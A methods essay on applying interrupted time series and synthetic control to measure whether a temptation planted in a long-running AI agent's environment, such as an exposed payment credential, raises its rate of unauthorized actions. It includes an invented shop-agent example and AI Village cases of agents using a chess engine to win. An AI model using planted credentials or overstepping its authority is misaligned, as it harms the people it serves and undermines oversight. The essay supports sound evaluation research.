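# Interrupted time series and synthetic control analysis of an AI agent's behavior around a planted temptation

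## What the analysis tries to find out

Interrupted time series analysis and synthetic control are statistical methods for estimating how an event affected a single person, place or system when nobody could randomize who would experience it. Economists and health researchers use them to study new laws, taxes and payment schemes. A researcher could also use them to estimate whether a temptation planted in an AI agent's environment changed its behavior, if the agent had already been running for days or weeks. A temptation here means an opportunity to gain something by acting against instructions or norms, such as an unguarded payment credential in a shared folder.

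### Long-running agents and planted temptations

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly. At each call, the model receives the result of its last action and chooses the next one, such as running a command or sending an email. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes agents whose process runs for hours or days and may involve thousands of model calls, and agents with an identity that outlives any single task. The AI Village is a public example. Its operators give several models a computer each, internet access and a shared group chat, and set them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. By the end of 2025, 11 agents were working there for four hours every weekday (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). A run is one continuous deployment of an agent or a team of agents, from start to stop. The members of a team are sub-agents.

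Most tests of agents are much shorter. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that the behavior that matters most in real deployments takes longer than minutes or hours to appear, and they ran populations of agents continuously for 15 days in a simulated town they built. Temptations can arise in open environments like this without anyone planting them. In the AI Village's chess tournament, the only checkmate wins came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves. Such an episode proves that the behavior can happen but gives little evidence of how the same agents would have behaved without access to a chess program. A researcher who waits for such episodes also cannot choose the temptation or its timing.

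Planting the temptation gives the researcher both choices. It also supplies a known date, which Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Interrupted time series model*, call critical to this kind of analysis. The injection is the moment the researcher places the temptation. The exposure is the moment the agent first perceives it, which may be hours or days later. The researcher still does not control everything else. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* compares the AI Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment, and the comparison fits most places where an agent could run for weeks.

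### Why a change after the injection is not enough

In an invented example, an agent does the purchasing and bookkeeping for a small online shop for 12 days. The researcher divides the run into 36 blocks of eight hours. The outcome is the number of actions per hundred in each block that fall outside the agent's assigned tasks. At the start of block 25, the researcher leaves a payment credential in a folder that the agent can read. The outcome averages 3.15 over the 24 blocks before the credential is placed and 6.15 over the 12 blocks after, so it nearly doubles.

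But the rate was already rising by about 0.1 per block, from 2.0 in block 1 to 4.3 in block 24. At that pace, it would have averaged 4.95 over the last 12 blocks even without the credential. The earlier trend therefore accounts for 1.8 of the 3.0 increase, leaving only 1.2 that the temptation could have caused. Something else may also have happened in block 25, so even that 1.2 may not be due to the temptation.

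Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, faced the same problem in British medicine. In 2004 the UK government began to pay family doctors for meeting targets in the care of chronic conditions. Quality standards for some of those conditions, including diabetes, had been public since 2001 or earlier, so care may well have been improving before the payments began. Comparing averages before and after 2004 would have counted any such improvement as an effect of the payments. After allowing for the earlier trend, the researchers found an effect on care for diabetes and asthma but none for heart disease.

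### The effect and the counterfactual

The effect of the temptation in a given block is a difference between two numbers:

effect in block *t* = observed outcome in block *t* − counterfactual outcome in block *t*

The counterfactual is what the outcome would have been in each block of the same run without the temptation. If the shop agent scores 5.9 in block 27 and would have scored 4.6 without the credential, the effect in that block is 1.3.

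Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, defines the effect separately for each period because it may take time to appear, and may then grow or fade. These changes over time seem likely to matter for agents. One agent that copies the credential into its notes could return to it in every later block, while another might open the folder once and be back to its usual work by the next day. The average effect over the last 12 blocks could be the same for both.

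The agent's log contains the observed outcome. It cannot contain the counterfactual, because from the injection onward the run has the temptation in it, and the version of block 27 without a credential never takes place. More detailed logging would not help. The whole problem of estimating the effect therefore comes down, as Abadie notes, to estimating the counterfactual. (Software does allow something close to a second history, a fork, in which two continuations start from one saved state and only one of them contains the temptation. Often there is no saved state to go back to.)

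### Two estimates of the counterfactual

Interrupted time series analysis estimates the counterfactual from the run's own past. The analyst fits a trend, usually a straight line, to the blocks before the injection and extends it across the blocks that follow. The effect is the gap between the extended line and what the agent did. In the shop example, the line reaches 4.4 in block 25 and 5.5 in block 36. A big advantage of the method is that it needs only one run. But it relies on the strong assumption that the earlier trend "would continue unchanged" without the intervention, as Kontopantelis and colleagues put it, and that no outside factor is systematically affecting that trend. This assumption gets harder to believe the further the line extends. Abadie considers the analysis of a single series effective for large short-term effects but more problematic for longer-term ones, because other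 shocks also affect the outcome.

A synthetic control builds the counterfactual from donors, which are other runs or sub-agents observed over the same blocks without the temptation. The analyst gives each donor a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, and chooses them so that the weighted average follows the treated run as closely as possible before the injection. After the injection, the average with the same weights is the estimate of the counterfactual. No single donor has to resemble the treated run. If the treated agent's outcome is around 4, one donor's around 3 and another's around 5, half of each gives a match. The method assumes that whatever else affects the treated run also affects the donors, and that the temptation does not affect the donors. The textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* stresses that the method compares the treated unit with others observed over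 the same period, rather than forecasting from the past.

Interrupted time series is decades older than synthetic control. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, reviewed 16 research designs against 12 threats to valid inference, and used the word "quasi-experimental" for designs that lack full experimental control. In their time-series design, a researcher measures something at regular intervals, introduces a change, and looks for a break in the measurements. Their example is an iron bar that has kept the same weight for months and then loses weight when someone dips it in nitric acid. The researcher can safely attribute the loss to the acid without comparing the bar to an undipped one, because iron bars do not lose weight by themselves. But the behavior of agents does change by itself, as does that of schoolchildren, whom Campbell and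 Stanley mainly had in mind.

Box and Tiao (1975) gave the design a statistical model for series in which neighboring observations depend on one another, and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index. Hamaker and Mulder explain that a model of this type adds the response to the intervention to the noisy process that was going on anyway, so the response can change over time in its own way. In one version, the effect in each block equals a fixed amount ω plus a fraction δ of the previous block's effect. With ω = 1 and δ = 0.6, a temptation that stays in place has an effect of 1 in the first block, 1.6 in the second and 1.96 in the third, eventually leveling off at ω/(1 − δ), or 2.5.

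Synthetic control began with a case where past data alone were of little use. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, wanted to estimate what terrorism had cost the economy of the Basque Country. Spain as a whole had gone through a downturn at the peak of the violence, so a projection from the region's own past would have mixed the effects of the two. The rest of Spain was also a poor comparison because it was less industrial and less wealthy from the start. So they built a synthetic Basque Country, weighted about 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid. Its output per person moved much like the real region's until 1975, after which the real region fell about 10% behind. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, developed the theory further and applied the method to the tobacco control program that California adopted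 in 1988. They estimated that by 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person per year than they would have without the program. Sales had already been falling in California before the program, and in other states too, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been of little use for measuring the program's effect.

### Drift, trend breaks and coincident events

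Three kinds of change can spoil these estimates, and long-running agents supply examples of all of them.

Drift is gradual change in behavior that would have happened without the temptation. For example, while the AI Village's agents were competing to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept recording interface errors in its memory and came to treat the next misclick as another system bug. Tekofsky leaves open whether a fresh copy of the model would have done the same. Steady drift doesn't distort a projection, because the fitted line already includes it. But drift that speeds up or levels off around the injection violates the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. Donors only partly solve this problem, because drift that comes from what one agent happened to write in its memory may not appear in other agents.

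A trend break is a sudden change in the level or direction of the outcome, whatever its cause. One occurred on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, on February 8, 2026. The platform limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and *Form Without Function* (2026) reports an 88% fall in actions. If a researcher had injected a temptation there some days later, a single line fitted to all the earlier data would have described neither the days before the limits nor the days after them. The analysis would have wrongly assumed that one trend held throughout the period before the injection. Some breaks are scheduled, as in the AI Village, where agents usually get a new goal every Monday.

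A coincident event is something other than the temptation that changes behavior at about the same time. The AI Village's operators closed the group chat to human visitors halfway through the merchandise competition. If someone had planted a temptation that day, a projection from the agents' past behavior could not have separated the two effects, because it assumes that nothing else intervened. Campbell and Stanley call this threat "history" and consider it the most definite weakness of the time-series design. They note that Pavlov's experiments on dogs would have been far less convincing on a busy street corner than in a soundproof laboratory. An agent with internet access is similarly exposed to outside events. Akkil and colleagues feed live weather and news into their simulated town, so its agents react to events no experimenter wrote, although the researchers can switch those feeds off.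 A synthetic control can account for a coincident event if the event also reaches the donors and affects them similarly, as closing the chat for everyone might. If the event reaches only the treated run, neither method can separate its effect from the temptation's.

### What researchers have published so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply either method to a temptation planted in an agent's run. *Form Without Function*, the nearest work on live agents, studies Moltbook, whose agents fetch a file of instructions from the platform every 30 minutes and carry it out as a checklist. The study uses archived copies of these files to identify six changes, and compares activity in the seven days before and after each one (only four days after for the last). The changes were ordinary platform rules with no temptation in them.

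The dates also show that several changes can happen close together in a live environment. A limit on comments took effect on January 31. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the platform had launched on January 27, suffered a security breach on the day of the new limit, and restarted on February 3. On February 5, the interval for fetching instructions dropped from four hours to 30 minutes. The cap on new agents came three days later, so each of these two changes falls within the other's seven-day window. The cap probably explains much of the 88% drop, because the drop is so large, but any of these events could have caused smaller differences in the same weeks.

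*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses more similar statistics. In simulated conversations where four language models tend to slip out of an assigned persona, it fits one slope before the point where a corrective prompt could take effect and another after it. It then compares the later slopes under five kinds of prompting with the slope in conversations that received none. A researcher with a single run has no such untreated conversations for comparison. Akkil and colleagues' platform can stage phishing attacks and sudden shortages in the middle of a run, which is similar to planting a temptation, but their published comparison varied only the models behind the agents.

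Other studies apply the methods to people's writing after AI tools arrived. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses both methods, and both show that the language of petitions changed. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) is more useful for studying an agent that drifts. It estimates how much the trends in scientific style shifted in November 2022, then repeats the calculation for dates when nothing notable happened, which is called a placebo test. For the word "across" in the AI corpus, the standardized change in slope is 6.10 at the real date and already 4.80 at a placebo date in January 2021. The real date gives the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, which suggests that something happened around then, but testing only that date would not have shown how much drift came before it.

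## Turning the agent's log into a time series

Interrupted time series and synthetic control both need one number per block, but an agent's log is a list of messages, tool calls and results. To convert the log, the researcher has to decide which behavior to count, how to measure time, where to split the series and who does the scoring. A bad choice can produce a break at the injection even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

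### Acts that only the temptation makes possible

The shop agent cannot use the planted credential before anyone plants it, so its rate of credential use is zero by construction in every earlier block. The counterfactual rate is also zero in every later block. Any payment the agent makes with the credential therefore could not have happened without the temptation, and comparing it with a trend line or donor cannot make that more certain. The remaining questions, such as how often the agent used the credential and how soon after finding it, can be answered directly from the log.

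The two methods are useful for behavior that was already possible before the injection, such as filing false reports or taking actions outside the agent's authority. The agent may already have been doing these things, so they might have become more common even without the injection.

It's best to record use of the planted credential separately from the general rate of unauthorized actions. Using the credential is itself unauthorized, so if it accounts for 8 of 400 actions in a block, it adds two percentage points to the general rate, whether or not the agent behaves differently elsewhere. The agent might even use the credential in place of some other unauthorized method, and a combined rate would hide the improvement in the rest of its behavior.

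### What a baseline of zero can establish

If a behavior was possible before the injection but never occurred, its true rate could still be above zero. A researcher might, for example, check 16,000 actions from before the injection and find no false reports. If each action has the same independent probability *p* of being a false report, the chance of finding none in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect, and warns against concluding that the drug doesn't cause it. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents that work on computer networks, where it takes a few hundred runs without damage to show that damage occurs in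 less than 1% of runs.

For 16,000 actions, the upper bound is 3/16,000, or about 1 in 5,300. At that rate, another 8,000 actions would contain 1.5 false reports on average. One false report after the injection would therefore be weak evidence of a change, but five would be much stronger evidence, because five or more would occur only about 2% of the time at that rate.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because an agent's actions depend on its earlier ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a similar problem with the near-zero rates that AI developers publish. It argues that repeated attempts at a single task, the basis of one OpenAI result, cannot simply be treated as independent trials. If the 16,000 actions come from 40 blocks and only the blocks are independent, the bound is 3/40, so up to 7.5% of blocks could contain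 a false report. The bound also depends on the share of false reports that the check catches. If it catches only 70%, the bound per action rises from 0.019% to 0.027%.

A row of zeros also gives the analyst no trend to project. A broader outcome can help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the scoring rule defines the event and therefore its rate. Counting every action outside the agent's authority, rather than only theft, might give a baseline of a few percent. But most of these actions may be trivial, like rewording a product description without asking.

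### Clock, blocks and the mix of tasks

The researcher can measure time in hours, sessions, steps (single actions) or tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Calendar time is usually the best choice if outside events matter or if the analysis uses donors, because it lines up events that happened at the same moment. It works badly for agents that are often idle, like those in the AI Village, for which sessions are better. Steps or tokens suit changes that build up as the agent works, such as a memory file filling up. But if the temptation slows the agent down, measuring time in steps will not show the slowdown.

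The clock can also change the result. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, compared 101 tasks that an agent did before it got a program that warns it about unproductive habits with 246 tasks it did afterward. The average number of steps per task fell from 22.2 to 14.0, and tokens per task fell by 44%. If this agent had taken exactly one unauthorized action in every task, its rate per task would have stayed the same while its rate per hundred steps rose from 4.5 to 7.1. (Deng also gives an overall average of 8.7 steps per task, which doesn't fit the other two figures, so the exact numbers may be off.)

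A similar choice is between counts and shares. The number of unauthorized actions goes up when the agent does more of everything, and it would have fallen sharply on Moltbook when the platform restricted new agents. The share of actions that are unauthorized avoids this problem, but it doesn't change when an agent's total and unauthorized actions both double, so it's worth plotting the total number of actions as well. Shares cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which affects the choice of statistical model.

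Shorter blocks give more points, but each point is noisier. Hudson, Fielding and Ramsay (2019), in *Methodology and reporting characteristics of studies using interrupted time series design*, reviewed 116 studies of health care. Most used monthly data, with a median of 18 points before the intervention and 19 after. A researcher could easily cut an agent's log into hundreds of blocks, but shorter blocks add no new actions. If the true share of unauthorized actions is 3% and each half-day block contains 400 sampled actions, chance alone gives the block's share a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. With two-hour blocks of 67 actions, it would be about 2.1 points, and one block in eight would contain no unauthorized actions at all. Very long blocks can hide an effect that lasts only a few hours, because they average it with the hours around it. If half-day blocks alternate between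 busy days and quiet nights, the analyst needs either a term for the time of day or whole-day blocks.

Even a well-chosen share can change because the mix of tasks changes, while the agent's disposition stays the same. Suppose 1% of the shop agent's bookkeeping actions and 5% of its purchasing actions are outside its authority. If it divides its actions equally between the two, the overall share is 3%. If purchasing grows to 80% of its actions, the share rises to 4.2%, although the agent is no more likely to overstep in either kind of work.

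In Deng's study, the agent's success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3% after the change. Deng had frozen the system prompt, which rules out new instructions as the cause, but acknowledges that the tasks may have shifted over those eight days. Analysts can adjust for such a shift by calculating the share separately for each type of task, then weighting the results by the task mix from before the injection. This overcorrects if the temptation itself leads the agent to take on more purchasing, because the new mix is then part of the effect. Reporting the share with and without the adjustment shows how much of the change comes from the mix.

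### Splitting the series at injection or exposure

Splitting the series at the moment of exposure is riskier than splitting it at the moment of injection, because the researcher chooses when injection happens but the timing of exposure depends partly on the agent. An agent that goes through folders it has no reason to open will find the credential sooner, and it may be overstepping in other ways during the same hours. Unauthorized actions could then increase just before the exposure and look like a response to the credential.

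Splitting at the injection avoids this but dilutes the effect. If the agent finds the credential six blocks after the injection and its rate of unauthorized actions then rises by two per hundred, the average effect over 20 blocks is only 1.4 per hundred. If it never finds the credential, the true effect is zero, and the run doesn't show how the agent would have reacted to it.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with interventions that take time to get going. Hudson and colleagues found that 17% of the studies they reviewed allowed for a transition period, with a median length of three data points. For an agent, I would be wary of setting the length of this period after looking at the outcome.

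The log gives the time of exposure, when the credential first appears in something the model reads. It is safer to choose the split point beforehand, using the injection for the main analysis and reporting the split at exposure as a secondary result.

### Scoring by an AI judge

Thousands of actions are too many for most researchers to label by hand. An AI judge, a language model that scores each action against written criteria, can do most of the work, but it makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how these affect a measured share:

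measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Sensitivity is the proportion of unauthorized actions that the judge flags, and specificity is the proportion of acceptable actions that it does not flag. When the true share of unauthorized actions is low, even a low false-alarm rate matters a lot, because nearly all the actions are acceptable.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a judge's error rates in *MM-ToolSandBox* by comparing its verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 agent transcripts. The judge missed 27% of the successes and wrongly passed 3.6% of the failures. A judge of unauthorized actions with the same error rates would report about 5.6% when the true share was 3%, and most of the actions it flagged would be acceptable. At a true share of 6%, it would report 7.7%. These constant errors therefore inflate the level but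 shrink the change from 3 points to about 2.1. An analyst who knows the error rates can solve for the true share, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction can add serious bias of its own if the judge is weak and the error rates come from a different kind of case.

A judge may also score the same transcript differently the second time. Ma and colleagues separated this noise from the variation between runs. When they ran the judge three times on the same transcripts, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. When they reran the agents from scratch three times, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. The rerun figures should include both the judge's noise and the agent's, yet Kimi's is smaller than its figure for the judge alone. Three repetitions are too few to estimate either standard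 deviation precisely, but the judge's noise was clearly not negligible.

Judge noise was a smaller part of the total variance in two other studies. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which used three judges together, found that the variance from generating new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from judging the same answers again. In *AgentLens* (2026), most of the variance over five runs of a coding agent came from whether it finished its tasks, rather than from the judge's scores. Random judge noise makes the series more scattered, but there's no reason for it to jump at the injection.

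A change of judge is more dangerous, because it can create a false break. Something similar happened in American health data in October 2015, when the country switched to new diagnosis codes. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) examined the insurance claims of more than 18 million people in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*. In one widely used classification, the rate of heart attacks jumped by 131.5% that month. The insured population had barely changed, and a second classification showed no meaningful jump. The first had begun to include a common type of heart attack that the second already counted. In both classifications, the rates for about 16% of categories changed by at least 20% at the switch.

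AI judges can shift like this too. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had judges score identical items before and after a change to the judge. A stricter prompt lowered most scores, by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a different model version raised most of them slightly, by up to 0.07. The direction of a shift would be hard to guess in advance. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three pairs of neighboring model versions on the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient than its predecessor and another was possibly stricter. The third gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so adjusting its average could not have made it useful. In Ma and colleagues' study, replacing the usual judge with a Qwen model raised the agents' success rates on identical transcripts by 3 to 12 points, which is as large as many effects a researcher might hope to find.

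The researcher can save the log and rescore all of it later. The simplest protection is to score every block after the run ends, in random order, with one version of the judge and one prompt. Removing the dates and any mention of the credential also helps, in case they bias the judge's scores toward suspicion.

If the scoring has to happen during the run, Li proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge scores repeatedly. The agent cannot affect these items' scores, so if the scores change, the judge has changed. The set has to be fairly large. With 200 anchors and one check for every five items in the stream, Li's method detected the switch to a new model version in all 60 simulated streams of one dataset and 50 of 60 in another. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 streams of each dataset. Before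 a planned switch, Zhang and Yang propose testing the new judge with about 200 calls on a similar fixed set.

Neither safeguard covers everything. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when the cases it scores change. A temptation might well lead to new kinds of cases that an anchor set from before the injection would not contain, so the researcher should also label some actions from after the injection by hand.

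### Fixing the outcome before the injection

These choices give an analyst many ways to search for a significant result. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Four clocks, three block lengths and two places to split the series allow 24 analyses of each outcome.

Researchers often depart from their published plans. In *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, Nguyen, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the protocols of 44 interrupted time series studies in health care with the published results. Of the 388 outcomes they could check, 52% were missing from the results, were missing from the protocol, or had moved between primary and secondary status. Of the studies they could assess, 74% had at least one such discrepancy, and the studies' own researchers explained only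 28% of the discrepancies. Across a larger set of 553 outcomes, 24% had no reported result.

This doesn't prove the researchers were hiding unwelcome results. Favorable results were about as likely as others to come with full figures (odds ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.53). But the comparison covers only results that appeared in some form, so it doesn't explain why other outcomes disappeared. All of these studies had published protocols, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that studies without one are worse.

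Vague outcomes are another problem. In one protocol, the outcome was the number of antibiotic prescriptions, but the results covered several antibiotics separately. Nguyen and colleagues recommend specifying the general concept, the measuring tool, the timing, the type of each individual measurement and how to combine the measurements. For the shop agent, the concept is acting outside its authority, and the tool is a named version of a judge with a fixed prompt. The judge gives each sampled action a yes or no, and the outcome is the percentage of yes answers in each half-day block.

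The researcher can try out different outcomes on the blocks before the injection, since they contain no effect of the temptation. This can reveal that an outcome's events are too rare to analyze, which was the most common reason studies gave for dropping a planned outcome. The researcher should record the final choice with a date before planting the temptation.

### The example in numbers

From here on, the invented example is a longer run of the shop agent. It lasts 30 days, divided into 60 half-day blocks, and the researcher samples 400 actions at random from each block. After the run, one judge with one prompt scores all 24,000 sampled actions. The outcome is the percentage of actions outside the agent's authority, not counting any use of the planted credential. The researcher plants the credential at the start of block 41, and the agent comes across it in that block. For simplicity, the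 mix of tasks stays the same and there is no difference between day and night.

| | Blocks | Sampled actions | Outside authority | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injection | 1–40 | 16,000 | 484 | 3.025% |
| After the injection | 41–60 | 8,000 | 480 | 6.0% |

The averages differ by 2.975 percentage points, a figure that still includes any trend already under way before block 41.

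## Fitting a segmented regression

Segmented regression, a form of interrupted time series analysis, estimates how much of the shop agent's 2.975-point rise comes from the earlier trend. It fits one straight line to the blocks before the injection and another to the blocks after it, then extends the first line forward and measures the gap between the two.

### The equation and its terms

A single equation describes both lines:

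Yₜ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Xₜ + b₃(t − 41)Xₜ + eₜ

- Yₜ is the outcome in block t, here the percentage of sampled actions outside the agent's authority.
- Xₜ is 0 up to block 40 and 1 from block 41 on.
- b₀ is the height of the earlier line at block 0, just before the run starts.
- b₁ is the slope of the earlier line, or the drift per block.
- b₂ is the jump, meaning the gap at block 41 between the later line and the extended earlier line.
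- b₃ is the slope of the later line minus the slope of the earlier one.
- eₜ is the distance between the block's actual share and the fitted line.

Before the injection, Xₜ is 0, so the equation reduces to b₀ + b₁t. Continuing that expression past block 40 gives the counterfactual. Software can compute it by setting the b₂ and b₃ terms to zero and predicting again, as described in *Piecewise Interrupted Time Series (Segmented Regression)*, the guide to the Python package CausalPy.

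The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the four coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared eₜ. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024) derives the formulas and shows that b₀ and b₁ depend only on the blocks before the injection. For the shop agent, the average block number in that period is 20.5 and the average share is 3.025%. To get the slope, b₁, the analyst multiplies each block's distance from 20.5 by its share's distance from 3.025 and adds up the products to get 266.5. The squared distances from 20.5 add up to 5,330, so b₁ is 266.5/5,330, or 0.05. The line has to pass through the point given by the two averages, so b₀ is 3.025 − 0.05 × 20.5, or 2.0.

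The line for the later blocks is flat at 6.0, so b₂ = 6.0 − 4.05 = 1.95 and b₃ = 0 − 0.05 = −0.05.

| Block | Earlier line, extended | Later line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 4.05 | 6.0 | 1.95 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| 60 | 5.00 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Average of 41–60 | 4.525 | 6.0 | 1.475 |

The estimated average effect is therefore 1.475 percentage points, about half of the plain before-and-after difference. The other 1.5 points are drift. The projection accounts for 362 of the 480 unauthorized actions in the later sample, and the analysis attributes the remaining 118 to the temptation.

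The equation must contain both b₂ and b₃ to keep the later blocks from influencing the earlier line. If the analyst leaves out the slope change, the two lines must be parallel. The flat later blocks then lower the common slope to 0.044, and the estimated effect becomes 1.64 points in every block. The temptation looks more harmful than before only because the agent's behavior after the injection has changed the estimate of its earlier drift.

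### A common coding mistake

Some analysts write the last term as b₃tXₜ, using the block number instead of the number of blocks since the injection. The fitted lines stay the same, as do b₀, b₁ and b₃. But the coefficient on Xₜ becomes 4.0, because it now measures the gap between the two lines at block 0, where the later line extended backward is at 6.0 and the earlier line is at 2.0. Reporting 4.0 as the jump would roughly double the estimated effect of the credential. Adding 41b₃ to this coefficient gives the correct jump, 4.0 − 0.05 × 41 = 1.95.

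| Last term | Coefficient on Xₜ | Where it measures the gap |
|---|---|---|
| b₃(t − 41)Xₜ | 1.95 | Block 41, the first with the credential |
| b₃(t − 40)Xₜ | 2.00 | Block 40, the last without it |
| b₃tXₜ | 4.00 | Block 0, before the run starts |

This mistake appeared in a tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), which printed the version with tXₜ but described b₂ as the change in level. Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected the equation in 2020. The tutorial's worked example, a smoking ban in Italy, had no slope-change term, so the mistake did not affect its result. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 153 studies of drug use published in 2021. Only 60 gave their equation and interpreted its coefficients,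 and 15 studies misread the jump in this way.

The mistake can change the conclusion even when the two numbers are close. Wang and colleagues analyzed data on Sicily's smoking ban with both codings. The estimated jump was −0.25 acute coronary episodes per 1,000 people (p = 0.002), and the coefficient from the other coding was −0.29 (p = 0.18). Anyone who mistook the second number for the jump would have found no clear evidence of an immediate effect.

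Starting the count at block 40 makes little difference for the shop agent, but it can matter when the outcome is changing fast. In *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, nickchk simulated a sudden rise in unemployment of 10 percentage points, followed by a steep decline. Setting time to zero in the last month before the rise gave a coefficient of 10.7, because the model extended the steep later curve back by a month. nickchk recommends subtracting the fitted value just before the event from the fitted value just after it. For the shop agent this gives 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0, which still includes one block of ordinary drift. Counting from block 41 avoids both the backward extension and the extra drift.

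Other ways of counting also work if the analyst interprets them correctly. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, studied an Australian rule that ended refills for low-dose quetiapine, an antipsychotic. Their slope variable equals 1 in the first month of the rule. The effect in that month is therefore the sum of two coefficients, 3,285 and 1,397, which gives 4,682 fewer prescriptions filled than expected.

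### The jump, the slope change and the average gap

The jump, 1.95 points for the shop agent, is the right number if the researcher wants to know whether the agent reacted at once. It is less useful for a temptation that the agent may not find for days or would only gradually learn to exploit.

The slope change suits gradual effects, such as an agent overstepping a little more each time nobody objects. But it is misleading when reported alone. The shop agent's later line is above the projection in every block, yet its slope change is negative, which could suggest that the credential improved its behavior. The negative sign only means that the gap between the two lines is narrowing. If both lines continued, they would meet in block 80, but the run ended in block 60. Schaffer and colleagues treat their own estimates as valid only within the period they studied, and the same caution applies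 here.

The average gap measures how much additional misbehavior the temptation caused. Over n blocks after the injection, it equals b₂ + b₃(n − 1)/2, which is 1.475 for all 20 blocks and 1.725 for the first 10, so the researcher should fix the period in advance. Unlike the other two numbers, the average gap over all 20 blocks doesn't depend on whether the agent's behavior after the injection followed a straight line. A least-squares line with its own level and slope passes through the average of its points, so this gap is the observed average minus the projected one. It still depends on the line fitted before the injection, and on whether extending that line is reasonable.

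Sometimes the gap at one time matters most, such as at the end of the run. Kontopantelis and colleagues calculated this gap for British diabetes care. In the first year of payments to doctors, care was better than the earlier trend predicted, but by the third year the improvement was smaller. An average over the three years would not have shown this decline.

### Delays, pulses and fading effects

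Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate several shapes an effect can take besides a jump followed by a straight line, including a change that starts after a delay and one that later disappears. The analyst can model most of them by changing Xₜ, but choosing the wrong shape can misrepresent what happened.

A delay is likely when the agent has to find the temptation on its own. In the earlier case, the agent finds the credential after six blocks and its rate then rises by two points. Fitting the standard equation with a split at block 41 would give a jump of only 0.2 and an effect that grows by 0.13 per block, reaching 2.6 at the end. The average gap would still be correct, but the analyst would mistake a sudden change for a gradual one.

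If the researcher knows the length of the delay in advance, as they might when the agent opens the folder only for a weekly stock check, they can switch Xₜ to 1 that many blocks later. Otherwise, they can leave out a transition period or give it its own segment. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 42 of the 153 studies allowed for a delay. The most common approach, used in 19 of them, was to ignore the delay in the main analysis and test its influence separately. This is consistent with splitting the series at the injection and reporting the split at exposure as a secondary result. Leaving out blocks also changes what is estimated, because the average no longer includes the time when the credential was present but unnoticed.

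A pulse is an effect that lasts for a single block. Its variable, Pₜ, is 1 in that block and 0 in all others. If the agent's rate rises by six points in block 41 and then returns to its earlier trend, the standard equation estimates a jump of 1.1 points and a falling slope. From block 55 on, the fitted line is below the projection, wrongly suggesting that the temptation improved the agent's behavior.

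An event's effect can have different shapes for different outcomes. Schaffer and colleagues describe an earlier study of negative media coverage of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The number of people who stopped taking statins rose only temporarily, but the number of prescriptions filled stayed lower. Similarly, an agent might search its folders for more credentials once but keep filing false reports for weeks.

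Many effects probably fade over several blocks instead of vanishing after one. The models in Box and Tiao's *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975) can describe such cases too. In symbols, they add the effect, mₜ, to the ongoing process, Nₜ:

Yₜ = Nₜ + mₜ

For the shop agent, Nₜ is the earlier line plus noise. A fading effect follows the same rule as the lasting effect described earlier, except that ω enters only once, through the pulse:

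mₜ = δmₜ₋₁ + ωPₜ

As before, δ is the fraction of the effect that carries over to the next block. An equivalent form of the rule is mₜ = [ω/(1 − δB)]Pₜ, where B means "take the previous block's value". The expression in square brackets is called the transfer function because it converts the pulse into the effect.

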